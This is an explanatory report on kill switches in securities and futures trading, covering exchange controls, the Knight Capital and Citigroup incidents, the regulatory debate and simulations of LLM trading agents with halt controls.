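NYSE does impose one pre-trade control on ordinary orders, a price check. For a share trading at $100, the exchange normally rejects an order to buy at $103 or more. Firms can set a tighter limit during the main trading session, but not a looser one.

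The requirement closest to a compulsory kill switch applies to options market makers. They post prices in many options at once, so a sudden market move can leave them with many unwanted trades. NYSE requires them to set a limit on their trading in the options on each underlying security, and rejects their orders and quotes if they haven't. The limit can apply to the number of trades, the number of contracts or the percentage of their orders that has traded, over a period the market maker chooses.

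This duty is weaker than it looks because the market maker can choose to receive only a notification when it breaches the limit. It can also set the limit as high as 500,000 contracts or 2,000 trades.

A second limit counts these breaches across all underlying securities and does stop trading. NYSE's default is 25 breaches within a tenth of a second, but firms can raise the number to 100 or lengthen the period. When the count exceeds the limit, the exchange blocks the market maker's new orders and quotes in every underlying security and cancels most of its existing ones. The market maker must then email NYSE's trade operations desk, whose staff approve the restart manually. After that, it must separately approve a restart in each of the securities that caused the breach.

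GlobalCapital's *OCC and options exchanges agree on pre-, post-trade risk controls* reported that the US options exchanges and their clearing house, the Options Clearing Corporation, had agreed to adopt controls that included a kill switch. Under the agreement, the exchanges would provide the switch, but Nasdaq made its version optional for firms.

The table compares the arrangements. "Trading firm" includes a broker that sends orders for clients.

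| Exchange and control | Who can trigger it | Manual or automatic | Who restarts trading | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, shares | Trading firm, by setting a limit | Automatic | Nasdaq staff, after the firm explains the stop | No |
| Nasdaq, options | Trading firm | Manual | Nasdaq staff, at the firm's request | No |
| Cboe, shares and options | Trading firm | Manual | Apparently the trading firm | No |
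| Cboe Futures Exchange | Trading firm or clearing firm | Manual | Trade desk; the trading firm may be able to lift its own block | No |
| NYSE kill switch | Trading firm; for shares, also a clearing firm with consent | Manual | Whoever imposed the block | No |
| NYSE credit limit | Trading firm or, for shares, a clearing firm with consent, by setting a limit | Automatic | Trading firm, sometimes with its clearing firm's approval | No |
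| NYSE limits for options market makers | Market maker, by setting a limit | Automatic | Market maker; NYSE staff must also approve after repeated breaches | Yes |

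## How often have kill switches been used, and what happened when firms needed one?

Exchanges and regulators publish very little about how often firms use kill switches. The clearest figure comes from Nasdaq, which reported in August 2021 that no market maker on its Nasdaq Options Market had used the kill switch to remove quotes that year, according to a notice from the SEC. In September, Nasdaq reported the same for two sister options exchanges, ISE and Phlx, in notices that the SEC (2021) published.

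The figure covers seven or eight months and only the part of the options kill switch that removes quotes. Nasdaq decided to withdraw the function by the end of 2021 for lack of demand. It first consulted individual market makers on ISE and Phlx and received no negative feedback.

On ISE the function had apparently lasted about two years. Nikolova's *Nasdaq ISE plans to expand Kill Switch risk protection* reported that the exchange planned to let members cancel quotes as well as orders. The SEC published a filing in the same words in November 2019.

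Market makers may still have pulled all their quotes at once on many occasions in 2021, using a "purge" request sent through the connection they already used for quoting. Like the kill switch, a purge removes the quotes and blocks new ones until the market maker asks to re-enter, but counts of kill switch activations don't include it. Nasdaq found that market makers used purges much more often than the kill switch, though it gave no number. Some purges may have been routine, for example if a market maker withdrew its prices before an economic announcement.

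Nasdaq gave no figures either for the automatic controls on its options exchanges, which remove a market maker's quotes when the market maker trades too much too quickly or loses its connection. Nasdaq kept the part of the kill switch that cancels orders but did not report how often firms had used it. According to the SEC, the Nasdaq Options Market still had a kill switch rule in May 2026, when it proposed giving the rule the same wording as a sister exchange's.

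The fact that nobody used Nasdaq's kill switch became public only because US exchanges have to explain rule changes to the SEC, and Nasdaq gave the lack of use as its explanation. An exchange with a popular kill switch has no such reason to publish a count. CME Group describes what its Kill Switch does but not how often it has been activated, and no comparable figure appears to be public for Cboe, NYSE or the European venues.

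Neither of the main sets of rules, RTS 7 and the CFTC's principles, expressly requires exchanges to publish kill switch activations. ESMA's 2026 briefing asks firms to collect statistics on their pre-trade controls, but those would count blocked orders, not kill switch activations.

### How many firms can stop their trading?

There is slightly more evidence on how many firms have a kill switch than on how many have used one. In a December 2013 letter to the CFTC, FIA (2013) summarised two surveys of its members. One covered firms that trade with their own money, and the other covered futures commission merchants, the brokers that handle customers' futures trading and usually clear it. All the merchants that responded had "some form of a kill switch or other means" of stopping orders when necessary.

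The words "other means" make this a weak finding. A firm whose staff could stop orders only by unplugging a server would count, even if orders already in the market stayed there. FIA reported separately that all the responding merchants could cancel orders, either with their own systems or through an exchange. But its summary doesn't give the number of respondents or any test results for how quickly the controls worked.

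FIA also had a reason to emphasise adoption, because it was arguing that firms had introduced controls voluntarily and that the CFTC should avoid detailed rules. For firms trading with their own money, the summary lists other controls that every respondent used, including limits on order size and throttles on repeated executions, but gives no figure for kill switches.

Firms that follow FIA's advice to treat the kill switch as a last resort will rarely use it, even if their algorithms often go wrong. A low count of uses could therefore mean that faults are rare, that other controls catch them, or that staff hesitate too long.

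The Chicago Fed's 2012 interviews suggest that faults were common, but don't show how many each firm had or how many ended because someone used a kill switch.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) against Knight Capital is the most detailed account of a firm that needed a kill switch and didn't have one ready. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent those to exchanges and other venues.

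On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for its router so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

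Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. Nobody noticed that the eighth server lacked the new code and still contained Power Peg.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system started sending emails to a group of Knight's staff. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Staff generally didn't review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

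When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly while the eighth sent child orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost over $460 million, up from the $440 million in early reports.

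Senior staff saw the position growing as soon as the market opened. It was in an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the growing position came from.

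They left the router running while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread to orders that the router had been handling correctly.

The SEC didn't explain in its order how Knight finally stopped the router, but it found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. The SEC said the technology team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, the team tried to find the fault before stopping the orders. Stopping the orders first would have given them time to look for the fault without adding to the position.

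Knight had some reason to hesitate. The router carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and stopping it would have interrupted customers whose orders were going through normally. But those customers would have lost only some trading time, while Knight was losing millions of dollars a minute.

Knight had already added an automatic stop to another system after an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its market-making desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated automated quotes from it when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed that system to stop quoting after receiving an execution, but it didn't broadly review its protection against erroneous orders from other systems, and less than a year later the router failed in a different way.

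### What an earlier stop would have saved Knight

Knight's purchases and sales left it with positions worth $6.65 billion in total. The router added an average of about $148 million a minute to these positions, and the loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

| Router stopped after | Total positions | Loss in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
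| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

On these figures, a stop after five minutes would have saved Knight about $409 million. The saving may have been larger, because the router was probably adding to the position more slowly at first, before the fault spread to more servers. A smaller position would also have been easier to close without moving prices against Knight.

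An automatic stop could have been faster still. At the average rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in less than a second, and the router could have stopped then if Knight had linked the limit to it. Such a tight limit might also have stopped the router on ordinary days, because the account held several kinds of position. A $100 million limit would have left room for those positions and still stopped the router within about 41 seconds.

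The best time for a manual stop was before 9:30, while Knight still had no unwanted position. Staff could have used the email warnings to find the fault then, but only if someone had recognised what they meant. A kill switch can't help at that stage unless staff have enough information to use it.

Kill switches at individual exchanges would have been harder to use than one at the router, because Knight was sending orders to more than one venue and staff would have had to stop trading at each one separately. Nasdaq did not yet offer a kill switch for shares.

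Two months after the incident, the SEC held a public roundtable on trading technology. According to an exchange filing that the SEC published, participants spent much of it discussing kill switches that would stop a firm's trading when it passed set thresholds, and those who commented generally supported the idea.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. That rule doesn't require a kill switch, so the charges concerned Knight's missing pre-trade controls and poor procedures. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its incident response.

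### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had many more automatic controls than Knight had, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened to the rest.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million as a hedge. The order entry system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. This created orders to sell 349 stocks across 13 countries, worth $444 billion.

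The trader did check the value, but an outside price feed had failed and the system had substituted a price of minus 1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed minus 58 million, which looked right. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, but the rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed all at once without reading the full list. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

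The surviving orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, where further controls stopped many of them.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed live until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

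Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the 42 orders they missed were worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in line with the usual volume of trading, which limited the damage by not sending the full amount to the market at once. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in less than 14 minutes and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

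### Who noticed, and who stopped it?

Citigroup had two teams that should have caught the error. The team that normally monitored orders from internal trading desks was on scheduled leave and had handed over to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, all linked to the same trader. The desk did not escalate them. As the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. They did not learn that their own firm was involved until after the trader had cancelled the orders.

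A separate team monitored Citigroup's trading for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the basket's value. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake almost by chance. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a position worth about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed a position worth $800 million, and growing quickly, that would gain if shares fell. The trader went back to the order entry system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

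Neither regulator explains why the earlier attempts failed. Their accounts of the morning don't mention the firm's kill functionality either, so the trader may have used the ordinary cancellation command for the basket. That makes the incident a poor test of the kill switch that RTS 6 requires, but it does show that a firm with dedicated monitoring staff can still depend on the person who made the mistake to stop it.

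Knight and Citigroup lost time at different stages. Knight's senior staff saw the problem as soon as trading began, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. At Citigroup, three-quarters of the delay came before anyone recognised the error, and the trader then took about three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order.

Citigroup sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares a second. At that rate, it had sold about $1.05 billion when the trader opened the risk screen, and it sold another $350 million before the cancellation. If the desk covering for absent colleagues had stopped the basket a minute after the last of its 284 alerts, Citigroup would have sold about $111 million and, in proportion, lost about $4 million instead of $48 million. These figures are rough because the actual rate probably varied as controls suspended some of the orders.

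### Limits that nobody had reviewed

A block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft warning at $100 million. The warning appeared at the bottom of the list of 711 messages and, because the price feed was down, could not show the basket's value.

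Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. They didn't review it again until after the incident, more than two years later. On 2 May the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount Citigroup sold.

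Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the incident and added the missing basket limit a week later. It also cut the maximum value of a single order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. The old maximum allowed an order for one stock to be more than 30 times the size of the whole basket the trader had intended.

The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders elsewhere in the firm had changed a maximum-value control 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. An automatic stop gives little protection if the people it is meant to restrain can move the threshold whenever they like.

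The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its algorithms one system at a time. Such tests could not show what would happen to a faulty order as it passed from the order entry system to CitiSmart and on to an exchange. A firm that tests its kill switch this way might find that each part works without learning whether one instruction would cancel every order.

The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. In the EU, ESMA (2024) said that it and national regulators began focusing on pre-trade controls after the crash, which Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* places in the Nordic countries. They sent questionnaires to a sample of firms, then launched a joint review.

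Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024) lists the review's four subjects: the design of the controls, credit and risk limits, monitoring and governance, and outsourcing to countries outside the EU. Kill switches were not among them. The focus on pre-trade controls was sensible, because better blocks would have kept the basket out of the market. But the EU's main response to the crash therefore produced no figures on whether firms can cancel their orders quickly when those blocks fail.

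### A block that staff only half lifted

There appears to be no detailed public account of a kill switch that someone triggered by mistake. The same PRA notice describes an earlier incident at Citigroup that shows how a different kind of stop can lead to a loss.

In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup had to place offsetting orders to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

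At that point, Citigroup was safe because neither order had traded. But the desk handling rejections saw only the purchase order. It split the purchase into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction with no price limit. It was too late to send the second. Nobody noticed the rejected sale until after the auction.

Citigroup had therefore bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The trader had not told the desk that the orders belonged together, and the desk's software did not link them.

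The exchange's limit worked as intended, and the loss came from restoring one of two orders that should have traded together. The same could happen after a kill switch cancels a firm's orders. A firm re-entering hundreds of them might restore the purchases before the sales that hedge them, particularly if the staff restarting its trading don't know why each order was there.

### Why successful stops rarely become public

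Suppose an employee notices a faulty algorithm after ten seconds and uses the kill switch, and the firm loses $20,000. The firm is unlikely to announce this. Its customers may never notice, and a regulator may have no breach to punish. The British interview study suggested that firms may also keep quiet to protect their reputations.

The Knight and Citigroup failures are well documented because they were large enough to lead to enforcement. The SEC's order came 14 months after Knight's failure, and the British notices came two years after Citigroup's. These documents also describe two smaller losses, Knight's $7.5 million in 2011 and Citigroup's $2.7 million in 2018, but only as background. The public might never have learned the details of those losses without the later failures.

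This selection can badly distort estimates of how well kill switches work. Suppose 1,000 algorithms go wrong and firms stop 950 of them in time with a kill switch. If 2% of the successful stops and 80% of the failures become public, the public record will contain 19 successes and 40 failures. Anyone relying on it would conclude that kill switches work about a third of the time, when the true figure is 95%.

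More generally, if *p* is the true success rate, *s* the share of successes that become public and *f* the share of failures that do, then:

share of successes in the public record = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Nobody can estimate *p* from the public record without knowing how *s* compares with *f*. If no successes became public, the record would contain only failures, whether the switch worked 10% of the time or 99%.

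Mistaken stops are probably also underreported. A firm that stops an algorithm that was working properly may lose an hour's business or a hedge, but it has little reason to publicise the error. Public cases may therefore make kill switches look less effective than they are and hide some of the losses they cause.

Even the cases that become public contain little about the kill switch. Regulators write enforcement documents to establish which rules a firm broke, and may leave out how it stopped trading. The SEC didn't explain what stopped Knight's router, and the British regulators didn't explain why Citigroup's trader needed several attempts. Those details would help other firms design and test their switches.

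Exchanges hold at least some of the missing data. Nasdaq reported that one function went unused in 2021. CME attaches a code to orders that its risk management tools cancel, and BrokerTec records requests for help from customers that trade by algorithm. A useful count would exclude tests and separate manual kills from cancellations triggered by automatic limits or lost connections. It would also include commands such as Nasdaq's purge, which do the same job under a different name.

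## Should the firm, its clearing firm or the exchange hold the power to stop?

The public record is too limited to show whether the firm, its clearing firm or the exchange uses kill switches best. The argument over who should hold one therefore rests on what each party knows, what it could lose and whether its kill switch would still work in an emergency.

### The trading firm knows most

A trading firm can see its positions on every exchange it uses, so it can tell a hedge from a mistake. It can also work out which algorithm sent an order, stop that one and leave the others running. An outsider can cancel the algorithm's orders and refuse new ones, but only the firm can switch off the algorithm itself.

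The firm also has its own money at stake. CTC, which trades for itself, told the CFTC that it had no incentive to take risks with badly designed systems, according to DSG's (2016) summary of comment letters.

That incentive did not make Knight Capital quick to stop its router, even though senior staff could see the losses growing. The incentive also weakens as losses mount, because the owners of a limited company can't lose more than they have put in. Suppose a firm has $20 million of capital and a faulty algorithm has already lost $15 million of it. If staff leave the algorithm running, it is equally likely to win back $10 million or lose another $30 million. Carrying on loses $10 million on average, so someone should stop it. But the owners keep $5 million if they stop, and either $15 million or nothing if they carry on, an average of $7.5 million. They therefore have a reason to carry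 on, and if the algorithm loses the $30 million, the clearing firm has to cover the $25 million that the firm can't pay.

### The clearing firm has less reason to wait

In that example, the clearing firm gains nothing if the algorithm recovers, so it would stop the trading at once. Its staff also have no mistake of their own to hide. It can see the client's trades on every exchange where it clears for that client, which is more than any one exchange can see.

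A clearing firm sees only part of a client's position if the client uses several clearing firms. Suppose the client has bought $50 million of futures through one clearing firm and sold $50 million of a closely related contract through another. The two positions roughly cancel out, but the first clearing firm sees only the purchase. If it stops the client and sells the futures, the client is left with a $50 million bet on falling prices.

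A clearing firm can also be too quick to stop a client. When it wrongly stops a healthy client for an hour, the client bears most of the cost and the clearing firm loses only some fees. It has more reason to hesitate with a very large client, which might take its business elsewhere.

### The exchange can act when the firm can't

Every order has to pass through the exchange's systems, so a stop there works even if the trading firm's computers have frozen, and the firm can't bypass it. FIA, whose members include trading and clearing firms, accepted in its 2013 letter to the CFTC that exchanges could be considered best placed to impose a kill switch. Citadel, a large trading firm, wanted exchanges to be able to block activity immediately if it looked erroneous and likely to affect other members materially.

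But an exchange can't see a firm's positions elsewhere, and several clients may share one connection. FIA argued that if an exchange can't single out the faulty client, the clearing firm should manage the problem instead.

An exchange may also face a legal claim if it stops a firm by mistake. The grain exchange MGEX warned the CFTC that compulsory use of kill switches could expose exchanges to liability, and asked for immunity. It pointed out that an exchange, a clearing firm and a trading firm could look at the same facts and disagree about whether to cancel. Barclays asked the CFTC to define what a clearing firm had to do to escape liability, but the CFTC declined, according to its 2015 proposal on automated trading in the Federal Register.

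FIA recommended agreeing the conditions for using a kill switch in advance. Exchanges and clearing firms should tell traders when they might use one, and should normally contact the trader first. Their staff should still have clear authority to act alone if the danger is immediate and nobody answers.

### The American debate after Knight

On 28 September 2012, eight weeks after Knight's failure, an industry working group sent the SEC a plan for limits at each exchange. Five exchange companies, FINRA and DTCC (the company whose subsidiaries clear American share trades) signed the letter, which the SEC published. The group's other members included 16 banks, brokers and trading firms.

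The group wanted a control that did not depend on price moves. By its account, prices had not moved enough in August for circuit breakers to stop the trading before it did serious harm. It proposed that each exchange track a firm's "Peak Net Notional Exposure" during the day. For each share, the exchange would subtract sales from purchases, then add up the results across all shares, counting long and short positions alike:

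exposure = sum over all shares of |value bought − value sold|

In the letter's example, a firm buys 100 shares at $10 and sells 40 of them, leaving a long position of $600. It also sells short 100 shares of another company at $5 and buys back 20, leaving a short position of $400. The exchange adds the two positions to get an exposure of $1,000. If it subtracted the short position from the long one, the total would be $200. The difference would have mattered for Knight, whose long and short positions added up to $6.65 billion but almost cancelled each other out.

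Under the plan, each firm would set its limit together with the exchange, and its clearing firm might be able to see it. The exchange would send warnings as the firm approached the limit, and the firm could raise it if the trading was sound. If the firm exceeded the limit, the exchange would automatically shut down the trading session. The limits would be compulsory for every broker.

The limits could also stop a firm that was taking no risk, because each exchange would count only its own trades. A firm that buys $80 million of shares on one exchange and sells the same shares on another has no net position in them, but each exchange would record an exposure of $80 million.

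The SEC held its roundtable four days later. Lou Pastina of the New York Stock Exchange suggested that exchanges could halt a broker whose trading volume passed a preset threshold, according to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle* (2012). Anna Ewing of Nasdaq supported kill switches but warned against treating them as a "big red easy button", as BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) reported.

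One participant described the decision to stop processing orders as a commercial one for each firm. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, disagreed, saying it also concerned the integrity of the market and confidence in it. If she was right, the trading firm can't be the only party with the power to stop, because it doesn't bear all the harm.

The panel could not agree on how to implement kill switches, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body. Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. The panellists wanted several layers and thresholds, and time to explain themselves before a switch was triggered.

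In a joint statement in November 2013, the Self-Regulatory Organizations (2013) reported that stock exchanges had been working for a year to agree on a single kill switch. Options exchanges had agreed only that each would improve its own.

Compliance Week reported that the exchange company BATS already had a kill switch and that the New York Stock Exchange's parent planned one. Nasdaq's 2014 switch for shares kept the warnings and automatic stop from the 2012 plan but made them optional, and the firms that most need an outside limit may be the least likely to set one.

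### Regulation AT

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have made kill switches compulsory for futures and placed controls on trading firms, clearing firms and exchanges. Each trading firm it covered would have needed a way to disengage its algorithms immediately, cancel some or all of its resting orders and block new ones.

The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT did not specify when a firm must use the kill switch, and it would have left each clearing firm to judge when to cancel a client's orders. It would therefore have ensured that several parties could stop a trader without requiring any of them to do so in a particular case.

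Even so, several commenters opposed the mandate, according to DSG. FIA thought other pre-trade controls would do more to prevent bad orders. CME supported kill switches but argued that compulsory ones could increase risk for some firms. AIMA, which represents hedge funds, stressed the disruption a kill switch could cause, particularly one at the exchange.

The 54 letters on the first version also criticized its other parts, especially a requirement for some firms to register with the CFTC and hand over their source code without a subpoena. After a public roundtable in June 2016, the CFTC received another 19 letters, all expressing concern. That November, it revised the proposal to require controls at two levels instead of three, the exchange and either the trading firm or its clearing firm. The revision treated the two firms as substitutes, although they know different things and can lose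 different amounts.

Another 27 letters followed, and in 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects the registration and source code requirements and any detailed list of risk controls. It does not single out the kill switch, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the CFTC considered kill switches harmful or unnecessary.

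The commissioners disagreed about whether exchanges and firms already had enough incentive to control these risks themselves. Brian Quintenz believed they did. Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, cited a case from autumn 2019 in which the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange then increased its penalties for excessive messages and began cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought this response was appropriate but argued that mandatory message limits could have prevented the problem. The case partly supports both commissioners, since the exchange acted without being told to, but only after the messages had surged.

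### Can stopping do more harm than good?

Opponents of compulsory or automatic kill switches often object that a stop can leave a firm unable to hedge its positions. Gelber and KCG, two trading firms, told the CFTC in response to its 2013 consultation that firms should still be able to enter orders by hand to reduce risk. CME argued that a kill switch should remove a firm from the market completely and that the firm could hedge with other tools. It said exceptions would make the switch too complicated and its effects too uncertain. The CFTC took a similar view and decided not to require exceptions, because they might add too much uncertainty or complexity or might not be technically possible.

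A rough calculation helps to compare the two risks. Suppose a stop leaves a firm with an unhedged position of $10 million for half an hour, in a market that typically moves 1% over a trading day of six and a half hours. If price moves are independent of one another, their typical size grows with the square root of time:

typical gain or loss = $10 million × 1% × √(0.5 ÷ 6.5) ≈ $28,000

Over the same half-hour, an algorithm that mistakenly bought $200,000 of contracts every second would add $360 million to the firm's position. The stranded hedge could cost much more than $28,000 in a crash, but the position at risk would stay the same size, while the faulty algorithm's position would keep growing. The danger to hedges is therefore a good reason to arrange another way to trade before an emergency, but not to leave a fast, faulty algorithm running.

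The harm to other traders is harder to estimate. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade warned the 2012 roundtable that automatically shutting the company off would destabilise the market. Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman in 2020, counted the sudden loss of a market maker's orders as a market disruption, alongside excessive messages and mistyped orders. Neither gave figures for the damage such a stop had done.

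*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested trading agents built on large language models in a simulated market with sudden price shocks. One control stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3% of a full position. Another, a fast, rule-based check outside the language model, could also halt the agent. With both controls, the price stayed within $0.20 of its path in a market without agents.

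The loss limit worked because it halted agents instead of selling their positions. If every agent that reaches its limit sells, the sales push the price down and more agents reach theirs. A kill switch that also closed positions automatically could set off the same chain of sales.

The controls restricted trading even in calm markets. With 400 agents using Google's Gemini model, the fast check caused 2.4 false halts an hour. With both controls, the agents' trading fell 58%, from 9.8% of their holdings an hour to 4.1%. Raising the fast check's trigger from three standard deviations to five reduced the false halts to 1.5 an hour. With the higher trigger, the largest fall in price after each shock was still within 1.5 percentage points of the fall in a market without agents.

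This is good evidence that halting traders who make a shock worse can help, but much weaker evidence about halting market makers, because the simulated market could function without the agents. In a real market where a few firms supply most of the orders, stopping those firms might cause the price fall the stop was meant to prevent.

That danger grows if many firms stop for the same reason. If ten market makers use the same software and the same threshold, one bad price feed could stop them all. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that adding more trading agents with the same underlying model does not spread the risk, and it treats a simultaneous withdrawal of their orders as a catastrophic event. Its remedies include using different models, capping the agents' combined orders and a kill switch for synchronised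 action. A kill switch that stopped every agent at once could itself cause a mass withdrawal of orders, so it would have to act before the agents had become a large part of the market or stop them in stages.

### Should a person or a preset limit decide?

The Chicago Fed recommended that a person decide whether to use a kill switch, after considering conditions inside the firm and in the market. TCL, another commenter, predicted that no exchange would hand control to an automatic switch, and suggested that monitoring systems alert staff who could use a manual one. Nasdaq introduced an automatic switch for shares soon afterwards.

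FIA and Gelber wanted both kinds of trigger. KCG, which Knight had become after a merger, proposed stages in which a firm's systems would automatically send only orders that reduced risk once its total risk passed a threshold, and supervisors could still stop everything. AIMA suggested separate triggers for minor faults, major faults and faults in the last 15 minutes of the trading day, when a firm has little time to correct a mistaken stop.

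The choice depends on how often an alarm is right and what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm signals a real fault, *L* the extra loss if people take time to discuss a real fault, and *C* the cost of stopping a healthy firm. Stopping automatically is better on average when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose that discussing whether to stop would add $5 million to the loss from a real fault, and that a mistaken stop costs $200,000. Stopping automatically is then better if more than about 4% of alarms are real. If the fault is slow and the discussion would add only $50,000, automatic stopping is better only if more than 80% of alarms are real. An automatic limit therefore suits fast faults, while a person should usually decide whether to stop for slow ones.

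The formula also helps explain why, as MGEX expected, three parties could disagree about the same facts. A trading firm bears most of the cost of a mistaken stop, but can pass on part of a very large loss to its clearing firm, which bears little of the cost of a mistaken stop. Other traders bear some of the cost of a mistaken stop and some of a very large loss, and usually have no say in whether to stop.

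### Why someone else often controls the restart

A firm that has stopped trading has a strong reason to restart quickly, and may be too ready to believe it has fixed the fault. Finextra's *Chicago Fed calls for tighter control of high speed traders* reported that the Chicago Fed found a case in which the repair of one out-of-control algorithm introduced a bug that caused another. Knight's attempted repair also spread the fault to more servers.

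The working group's 2012 plan would have kept a firm out of the market until an authorised person at the firm confirmed by phone that it could return and the exchange accepted. Nasdaq adopted a similar rule for its share switch. With a call required, the employee who most wants to resume trading may not be able to do so alone, and the firm has time to check what it owns.

Exchange staff can't inspect the firm's code, though, so they mostly rely on what the firm tells them. They can check that the caller has authority and that the explanation makes sense, but a confident caller with a bad diagnosis would probably pass. A clearing firm is better placed to ask about the remaining positions, and it has its own money at risk if the answer is wrong. This supports letting a clearing firm keep its own stop in place until it is satisfied, as CME does.

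If the stop was a mistake, the firm loses business every minute it waits for outside approval to resume, and the party giving approval usually doesn't bear that loss. The case for a second approval is therefore strongest after a fault that lost money or that nobody has explained, and weakest when a healthy firm has simply reached a limit on a busy day.

### Why the systems have several layers

No single party combines the best information, the strongest incentive and a stop that works no matter what has failed. The Chicago Fed therefore called for risk controls at every step of the trading process. Citadel and ICE, a futures exchange company, also wanted controls at several levels. MFA, a trade body for fund managers, considered multiple layers inefficient and preferred standard controls at the exchange and the clearing firm.

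Letting the firm, its clearing firm and the exchange each stop trading makes a missed fault less likely but a mistaken stop more likely. If each party missed one fault in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But if each also stopped the firm by mistake on 1% of days, the firm would be stopped by mistake on about 3% of days.

In practice, the three parties' mistakes are linked, because all three may rely on the same late or incomplete trade reports and each may wait for another to step in. Layers of control also do little if many firms leave them switched off. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, one control stopped agents from acting on a fake headline unless another source confirmed it. When a random quarter of the 800 agents lacked the control, the headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs.

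Exchange controls are weakest against a fault that spreads across exchanges. Suppose a firm has a limit of $50 million on each of 12 exchanges, and a faulty algorithm buys $40 million of shares on every one. The firm now has $480 million of unwanted shares, but no exchange has a reason to stop it because each position is below the limit. If one exchange does stop it, the algorithm may send its orders to the other 11.

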